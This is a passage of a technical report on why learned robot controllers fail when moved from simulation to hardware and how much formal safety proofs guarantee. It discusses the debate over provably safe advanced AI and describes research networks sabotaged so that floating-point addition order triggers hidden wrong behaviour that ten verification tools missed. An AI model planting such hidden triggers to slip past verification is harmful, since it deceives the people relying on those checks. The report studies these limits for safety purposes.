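Leaving out one kind of variation at a time, as with the Fetch arm, gives weaker evidence about what the simulator got wrong, partly because one variation can make up for the absence of another. Wu and colleagues judged random delays unnecessary, but only with random response factors and random forces both in use, and either of these may also have prepared the policy for some timing errors.

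Comparing flight logs with the model has a different weakness, because it can reveal a mismatch without showing that it mattered. For the Bebop, Ferede and colleagues compared measured and modelled moments on one forward leg, after filtering out changes faster than about 16 Hz from the sensor data. The comparison could not have shown any error faster than that.

A simulator's accuracy on logged data can be a poor guide to how well it predicts performance. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues fed recorded commands from their Crazyflie flights through the simulated motors and found average rotor-speed errors of 2.3 to 3.6 percent. The electrical part of the model was most accurate for Stock, the policy with the low thrust cap, but simulated and real lap times agreed best for High-V, the policy with the raised cap and the voltage reading.

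Replay is more useful for ruling causes out, as it largely did for the battery on the fastest circle.

A successful repair is also weaker evidence of the cause than it may seem. The Bebop's moment estimate corrected the dive, but it also corrected for a weight hung on one side. Its success is evidence that an unmodelled moment was acting on the Bebop, but it doesn't show where that moment came from.

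Confident wording is a poor guide to how well supported a diagnosis is. Ferede and colleagues measured the Bebop's missing moment but wrote only that it "might explain" the dive. In their later racing study, they were equally cautious about the motors, which they described as "potentially explaining" the lost performance. But Cao and colleagues call the linear controller's poor fit the "primary reason" their residual policies crashed, and Curcio and colleagues say much the same about their linear controller in the wind. Neither team isolated this cause on its own drone. Both cite as support the study of Swift, a different aircraft, whose conventional controller had failed in simulated tests.

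### Effects that engineers knew about

Many of the omissions were deliberate, and some made a proof possible. Leaving out the racing car's slip angle seems to have done no harm, but the linear quadrotor controller, whose proof ignored wind, failed in front of a fan. Other omissions saved work. The Zurich group's simple airflow model reduced computing time, and ignoring that rotors speed up faster than they slow down avoided extra measurements. The obstacle to including the racing car's reflections was training a controller that could handle them.

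Other teams knew about an effect and dealt with it without modeling its physics. Wu and colleagues list voltage fluctuations among the causes of unpredictable motor response, but they multiplied the simulated response by random factors instead of modeling the battery. In early tests of the two Delft racing drones, propeller vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. Ferede and colleagues compared three damping materials and mounted the flight controller on gel pads. The same limit contributed to two crashes of the group's competition drone, so damping didn't fully solve the problem at higher speeds.

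When engineers know that a simulation leaves something out, they can test for it before the machine moves, as the Zurich group did with delay. The Delft group could not do this for the Bebop's pitching moment, which it discovered only after the drone dived.

### Controllers at the limit of their model

Suppose a controller chooses how hard to fly, θ, and its score rises with θ until the drone reaches a physical limit L:

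score = θ if θ ≤ L
crash if θ > L

Training in a simulator pushes θ up to the simulated limit L. If the real limit is 5 percent lower, the drone crashes. If the score instead had a smooth peak, a small error in the model would lower the score only slightly, because the drop near the peak grows with the square of the error.

If L varies by a fraction p in either direction during training and crashes are penalized heavily enough, the best choice is θ = (1 − p)L. The controller then loses a fraction p of its performance but can tolerate an error of the same size.

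The Delft racing networks roughly follow this pattern. Compared with no randomization, ranges of 10, 20 and 30 percent lowered the 3-inch drone's average simulated speed by 4, 14 and 22 percent, and the 5-inch drone's by 7, 12 and 29 percent. The networks without randomization were only 4 to 8 percent faster in simulation than those with the 10 percent range, and they couldn't fly the real course at all.

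These networks came close to the fastest possible lap time only for the paths they flew. Ferede and colleagues calculated that the 5-inch drone could complete a lap in 1.07 seconds, ignoring drag. Their fastest networks took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. They were slower than the calculated lap mainly because they stayed well away from the edges of the gates. When the calculation required the drone to pass through the centre of each gate, the best possible lap was 1.53 seconds, only slightly faster than the networks' time in simulation.

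Some cases suggest that flying near a limit doesn't always ruin transfer. High-V had the raised thrust cap and the fastest races, but its lap times matched the simulation better than Stock's. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the drone had to roll almost 90 degrees to pass through a vertical slot. Its policy drove the roll rate to the maximum of 6 radians per second, and the drone still got through in most attempts. However, the researchers had set that maximum in software and capped thrust at about twice the drone's weight, so the motors may still have had power to spare.

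The racing car hit walls while driving well below its top speed, and NF1's motors overheated in flight that a conventional controller handled without trouble. Optimizing to the limit doesn't explain these failures, although it does make errors in thrust, motor response and delay more harmful.

### What the published record leaves out

Researchers often mention failures only in passing. Kaufmann and colleagues give one sentence to the rotor-level policies that "could not be deployed". The Delft study doesn't report how many flights the saturated accelerometer spoiled. Curcio and colleagues show the failed first-stage cart-pole controller in a figure without stating how many times they ran it.

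Even carefully reported tests usually have few repetitions. By the calculation used for the simplest statistical certificate, 3 runs without a failure are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, and 10 such runs with a rate of up to 26 percent. It would take 299 runs without a failure to confirm on hardware, at the same confidence, that a controller fails at most 1 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues call it impractical to reset their machines for every possible scenario, so they concentrated on difficult ones. This makes failures easier to find but harder to interpret, because a certificate that allows failures in 1 percent of scenarios could be correct even if the controller fails in one chosen for its difficulty.

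How researchers choose which network to test also affects the measured gap, making it larger or smaller depending on the method. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained three networks per setting and excluded any that failed in 1 percent or more of simulated runs at any of three voltages. They flew the one with the best simulated performance, choosing it before they saw any hardware results so that they could not select a network because it happened to fly well. But the network with the best simulated score is also more likely to be one whose performance the simulator overestimates, so its gap may be larger than that of a typical network. Cao and colleagues also selected by simulated score. The Neuroflight measurements are biased toward a smaller gap, because they come from the only one of dozens of networks that could be controlled in flight.

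This record includes especially few verified controllers. Among the machines in the table, only the racing car had learned controllers with a formal proof. Both statistical studies used the same two machines and came from overlapping teams.

Publication probably filters the cases further, because a team that never finds out why its controller failed has less to publish. The Lincoln, Donkey Car and LoCoBot studies report failures without a repaired controller, but they set out to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the other failures in the table appear in papers that also present something that worked. Even among driving studies of the gap, few report safety outcomes.

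## How much a proof about a model says about the machine

Several of the racing car's verified controllers hit walls, although nobody has reported an error in the proofs. A short probability argument shows, in part, how much a correct proof about a model should raise confidence in the machine.

### A guarantee with an unknown in it

Take one run of the physical machine. Let C mean that the model covers this run, and let S mean that the run satisfies the proved property. If the proof is sound, every covered run is safe, so

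P(S) ≥ P(C)

The machine can also do something the model doesn't allow and stay safe anyway. Including those runs gives

P(S) = P(C) + P(S and not C)

The proof says nothing about the size of either term on the right.

The loop discussed earlier, s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t) + w(t), is safe while |s| ≤ 1, where w is a disturbance. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, a state that starts in the safe region stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This proves the model safe for a run of any length. Now suppose that on the real machine the disturbance exceeds 0.1 in one step out of a thousand, independently of the other steps. At 50 steps per second, a 10-second run has 500 steps, so the disturbance stays within the bound for the whole run with probability 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. If the disturbance exceeds 0.1 only once in a million steps, that probability is 99.95 percent. The proof is the same in both cases,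 so the only way to tell which one applies is to measure the disturbance.

The machine's real probability of safety may be well above 61 percent, since one large disturbance does no harm when s is near zero, but the proof doesn't establish a higher figure.

The argument also works backwards. If a verified controller violates the proved property, at least one of these premises was false:

- The proof and the tool that produced it contain no errors.
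- The run started in the verified set and lasted no longer than the proof covers.
- The software on the machine computes the same function as the verified network.
- The model covers the machine, its sensors and its surroundings.

A proof's list of premises narrows the search for a cause. An unverified controller that hits a wall may steer badly even in an ideal corridor. With a verified controller, engineers can set that explanation aside and check the premises. The list doesn't help when the proved property doesn't cover the damage, as with NF1's overheated motors.

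### What the racing car's results imply

In the preprint, the seven racing-car controllers with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs with the reflective walls covered and in 47 of 70 with them exposed. The share of runs the model covered can't exceed the share that were safe, so these results suggest it was at most about 91 percent in the first condition and 67 percent in the second. The true coverage was probably lower, because some safe runs may have had missing rays that did no harm.

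The proofs were the same whether the walls were covered or uncovered. Nobody could have predicted from the proofs alone that uncovering the walls would reduce the number of safe runs by 17, because they contain no information about how shiny the walls are, which could only be learned from the corridor itself.

Strictly speaking, the model covered no real run, because its laser readings are exact and even the good readings on the real car were often a few centimetres off. The bound then becomes P(S) ≥ 0, which is true of any controller. To get a useful guarantee, engineers need a margin. If every run of the model stays at least m from the walls, and the real car stays within a distance ε of some run of the model, then the real car stays at least m − ε from the walls. The proved margin was 0.3 m, although the car's width uses up part of it because the model treats the car as a point. That margin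 is enough for a few centimetres of ordinary error, but not for a wall that the laser registers as open space for several commands in a row, since the car covers 24 cm between commands.

Covered runs are a subset of safe runs, so counting safe runs on hardware always gives a figure at least as high as counting covered ones. For a single controller in a single corridor, a proof therefore can't improve on the safety rate that engineers get by driving the car and counting crashes.

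The advantage appears when the controller changes. With hardware tests alone, it takes 459 runs without a failure per controller, or 5,508 in all, to show with 99 percent confidence that each of twelve controllers fails at most 1 percent of the time. Measurements of sensor errors and tyre behaviour can be reused for all twelve, and so can later proofs. This saving is limited because controllers visit different places. A controller that drives closer to a shiny wall will lose more rays than were measured with another controller.

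### An old argument about ordinary software

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The racing car failed in a similar way, except that its sensor missed an echo instead of receiving an unexpected one.

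Smith distinguishes the relationship between a program and a model of the world from the relationship between that model and the world itself. Mathematical logic provides a precise theory of the first. Smith writes that there was no theory of the second, and that it wasn't clear one could be formal. Every model has to leave things out, because a model that included everything would be useless, but actions take place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. For example, a traffic light that detects vehicles by their metal can work exactly as specified and still fail to detect a cyclist, because the bicycle contains too little iron.

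According to Smith, a robot arm reaching for a part on a conveyor belt can use its cameras and force sensors to check how well its internal model matched the real part. But this feedback only helps if the machine can keep working after a mistake.

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a stronger claim in *Program verification*. He argues that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a computer, because that is part of a physical process. On this view, no general method for guaranteeing how programs perform can be completely reliable, even in theory.

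Ten researchers replied angrily to Fetzer's article in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They argued that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that Fetzer had ignored papers that carefully set out the limits of proofs. They also pointed to successful work on verifying compilers, operating systems and computer hardware.

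Fetzer's answer, printed with the letter, distinguishes absolute verification, which is conclusive, from relative verification, which isn't. Only relative verification applies to physical systems. The computer hardware the ten had in mind is physical, so on Fetzer's account any proof about it is relative.

Apart from the insults, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both accept that a proof can't guarantee that a physical computer will behave correctly. They disagree about whether anyone had claimed otherwise, and about how much a proof is worth without that guarantee. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later took a position very close to Smith's. In a column quoted by egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

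In *Fetzer*, a short message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that no running program can ever be verified. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is always true, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even when the program is running on real hardware. But such a specification rules nothing out. Proving a property that does, such as "the car doesn't touch the wall", requires assumptions about the car and the wall.

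Paulson (2025) gives a more practical answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Programmers routinely assume things that everyone knows to be false, such as that the hardware never fails and the compiler is always correct. Paulson writes that people have to address every such assumption somehow, but not necessarily by formal verification. For the racing car, covering the walls addressed one assumption without mathematics.

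The assumptions behind a learned controller are usually much less likely to hold than those behind an ordinary program. Manufacturers design processors to behave like their logical description and test each one, so for a program that sorts a list, P(C) is close to 1. A robot's controller may depend on corridor walls that were not designed to match the laser model, or on wind that no manufacturer can keep within the stated bounds.

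### The dispute over provably safe AI

The same issue returned in a debate about whether proofs could make advanced AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Their central argument is that even the most intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They expect AI to do the hard work of finding the proofs, and much simpler programs to check them. Their proposal also covers physical devices, which they call provably compliant hardware.

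That argument depends on where the impossibility holds. In the model of the racing car's corridor, a crash was provably impossible.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues make explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a safety proof depends on a model of the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They ask for quantitative guarantees, so the result can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

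Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's physical behaviour over short periods. The threats that worry people most are too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody can measure the state of the world precisely enough for such a model.

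Both positions are consistent with the inequality P(S) ≥ P(C). Supporters want to raise P(C) with better world models, while Dickson doubts that anyone can raise it far enough, or even estimate it, outside narrow settings. The racing car example supports some of that doubt. The proof covered 7 seconds of driving in a corridor 1.5 m wide, and one material property of the walls was enough to invalidate it.

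Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow a wide range of behaviour, including faults, so that it covers more real runs. This works in principle, and Waite and colleagues did it when they added missing rays to the car's sensor model. But a wider model also allows more ways to crash, so either the proof becomes much harder, as theirs did, or the controller is no longer safe in the model. The debate about advanced AI concerns far larger worlds, so the racing car can only illustrate this difficulty, not show how serious it will be.

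### Failures that 30,000 steps of testing missed

A proof attempt can be useful even when nobody knows P(C), because it may reveal that a controller is unsafe in its own model. For example, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. They then tried to verify it formally, expecting it to be safe or nearly so.

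Their method avoids following the motion step by step, as the racing car's proofs did. It has three stages:

1. Prove that a general rule keeps the machine safe forever. The rule states which commands are acceptable in each state and allows many different controllers.
2. Turn the rule into a formula that connects the measured state to the acceptable commands.
3. Check that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state that the machine can reach while following the rule.

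If the third stage succeeds, the proof also applies to the network, over an unlimited time span. If it fails, the tool lists the regions of states where the network chooses an unacceptable command.

Verification failed for the Zeppelin. In 4.1 hours, the tool mapped every potentially unsafe region and found 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The network chose potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the state space. Testing had missed this because the simulator drew each gust at random from a uniform distribution, and only particular sequences of gusts led to a crash.

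A rough calculation shows how easily testing can miss such a sequence. Suppose a crash takes ten gusts in a row, each from the worst tenth of the range. If the gusts are independent, the probability that such a sequence begins at any given step is one in ten billion, so a test of 30,000 steps has about a three in a million chance of containing one. Real gusts last for a while and tend to keep their direction, so a sequence that almost never occurs in this simulator could be fairly common outdoors.

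The same method also helped to repair a controller. Teuber and colleagues trained a network for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. If p is the distance between them, v the speed at which the gap closes and B the strongest braking, the rear car can still stop closing in time as long as

v² ≤ 2Bp

B is 100 in the model's units. In one counterexample, the gap is about 5 and closes at a speed of 25. Braking takes 25² / 200 = 3.1 units of distance, so the car could have avoided the crash, but the network chose the wrong command.

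About 3 percent of the network's inputs led to unsafe commands. The researchers retrained it twice, each time starting roughly 13 percent of the runs in the regions that the tool had found. The new network was provably safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08, which an emergency brake could handle. Ordinary testing would have given them examples of crashes, but it would not have found every region that needed more training or confirmed that only one small region was left.

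The method needs a general rule that has already been proved safe. Such rules exist for car following and aircraft collision avoidance, but not for most robot tasks. The results also apply only to formal models. Teuber and colleagues didn't test the method on a real Zeppelin or car, so nobody knows how often the repaired network would be safe on hardware.

### A proof and a simulator that described different cars

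Most learned controllers are trained in one model and, if they are formally verified at all, verified in another. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found that these two models can be inconsistent even before any hardware is involved, a problem they call the "model2sim" gap.

Their task came from a public challenge, which supplied a simulator called highway-env and a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway. They worked from the specification and proved that a car following a certain rule never hits the car ahead. The proof allows for delayed reactions, for brakes that are sometimes weaker than their maximum, and for a car ahead that may brake as hard as it can at any moment.

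The simulator didn't match the specification, in which the "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the supplied configuration, the command lowers a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car moving at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when the network issues a brake command. No proof based on the specification could apply to a network trained in this configuration, so Prebet and colleagues changed it and trained a network whose commands act directly on the car.

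This network drove without crashing in its own simulator, but verification found 14,917 regions with unsafe commands. The researchers simulated drives starting in those regions and found hundreds of collisions, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They then trained a second, smaller network. This time, 80 percent of training runs started in states from which braking could still prevent a crash, and at each control step another car had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop.

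| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with unsafe commands | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random tests, car ahead brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The crashes in the second and third rows come from starting points that the verification tool selected, so they aren't crash rates. The random tests also differ slightly, because the first network had to cope with weaker brakes. Even so, the last row shows that the first network crashed into nearly every hard-braking car, a situation it had almost never met in training. The second network passed all 1,000 random tests, more than twice as many as the simplest statistical certificate requires for a 1 percent bound, but still crashed from thousands of starting points.

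Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases with normal traffic and 40 with a hard-braking car ahead, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start, which is safe according to the proof. These crashes happened because the simulator uses Euler's method, which moves a car forward in small time steps and treats its speed as constant during each one. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs exactly 40 m to stop. The method gives 41 m with ten steps per second and 40.1 m with a hundred, so a car with half a metre to spare in front of a stationary obstacle crashes in the coarser simulation. When the researchers used finer steps, these "Euler crashes" disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's own commands remained.

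In this case the simulator was wrong and the proof was more reliable. Prebet and colleagues point out that this isn't always so. They trusted the proof because a written specification supported it, and many projects have no such document.

The researchers also tested two safeguards that check each command while the car drives. One replaces an unsafe command with braking, and the other picks the safe command that the network ranks highest. Each reduced the first network's 996 crashes to none. The second safeguard normally includes another check, which compares the observed traffic with the proof's model and lets the safeguard step in only when they match. This check in effect measures whether the model covers what is happening. In early experiments it failed in most states, even though the "real world" was just another piece of software. The safeguard would have been switched off in those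 states, so the researchers had to relax the check.

### A network that changes with the order of addition

Even if the model of the car is perfect, the proof still depends on the assumption that the software computes the verified function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) challenge this assumption in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Verification tools usually prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

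In single precision, a common number format, a computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the same sum comes out as 1, which is the exact answer.

Szász and colleagues built this difference into networks that recognise handwritten digits. A hidden unit computes a sum of this kind, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. On an ordinary processor, one of these networks recognised 98.11 percent of the digits when it processed them one at a time but only 0.11 percent when it processed them in groups of ten, because the software did the additions in a different order.

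The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verification tools on their networks. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the network that reacts to number precision and in the hardest of the networks that react to order. The tools accounted for rounding only to keep their own calculations about the exact network correct.

These networks were sabotaged, and none of them controls a machine. In a normal controller, rounding usually changes a command by far less than sensor noise does, so it is an unlikely cause of the failures in this report. Rounding matters more when someone else supplies the network and might want to hide something. A small controller that always adds numbers in the same order is also easier to protect. According to Szász and colleagues, one common method of computing bounds becomes reliable for the deployed network if it uses exactly the same order of operations,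 precision and rounding rules as that network.

### A safety filter on a slippery track

The inequality P(S) ≥ P(C) treats each run as either covered or not covered. In practice, a model can be slightly wrong, and a controller with some margin may become slightly less safe. A test in simulation shows this happening. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) built a learned safety filter for a racing car of the same type as the one that hit the walls. A planner proposes commands, and the filter uses a learned model of the car's motion to change any that would put the car in a state where it might be unable to avoid an accident. The researchers proved that the filter never exceeds the limits of the steering and motor, but not that the car never crashes. The evidence for its safety comes from simulation.

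The filter worked very well at the friction it was trained on. On 200 new obstacle courses at 4 m/s, the planner crashed or left the track 12 times without the filter and never with it. Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the simulated track's friction from 1.0 to 0.85 and 0.70, without changing the filter, and ran 16 courses at each value.

| Friction | Unsafe runs, planner alone | Unsafe runs, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter |
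|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

At the lowest friction, the filter prevented most unsafe runs but let one through. With only 16 courses, even the difference between 7 and 1 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A margin in the filter may explain the unsafe run. The filter limits sideways acceleration to 80 percent of what the tyres can deliver at the assumed friction, or about 7.8 m/s². At a track friction of 0.85, the tyres can still deliver 8.3 m/s², so the limit remains safe. At 0.70, they can deliver only 6.9 m/s², so the filter may allow turns the car can't make. The researchers didn't test whether this caused the unsafe run.

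When the filter can't meet all its safety conditions at once, it relaxes some of them by as little as possible. It did so in 0.16 percent of steps at the original friction, 1.4 percent at 0.85, and 1.0 percent at 0.70. Engineers could record this rate on a real car as a warning that the model no longer fits, before anything crashes. They couldn't use it to judge how bad the mismatch is, since the rate was lower on the more slippery track.

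A safety filter proven for the wrong model can also make a robot less safe than no filter. As a baseline, Vamsi and colleagues tested a conventional filter whose safety condition holds for a kinematic car, a simple model that ignores tyre forces. On a simulated car with slipping tyres and a lagging motor, it was unsafe in 58 of 200 runs at 3.5 m/s and 70 of 200 at 4 m/s. The planner without a filter was unsafe in 1 and 12 runs at those speeds.

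The learned filter also fails abruptly past a certain point. Vamsi and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with a single safety condition, that errors in the learned models change the command by at most a certain multiple of the errors' size. That multiple grows very quickly as steering loses its influence on the car's safety. At 6 m/s the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, and the filter gets the steering direction wrong and steers the car into the wall.
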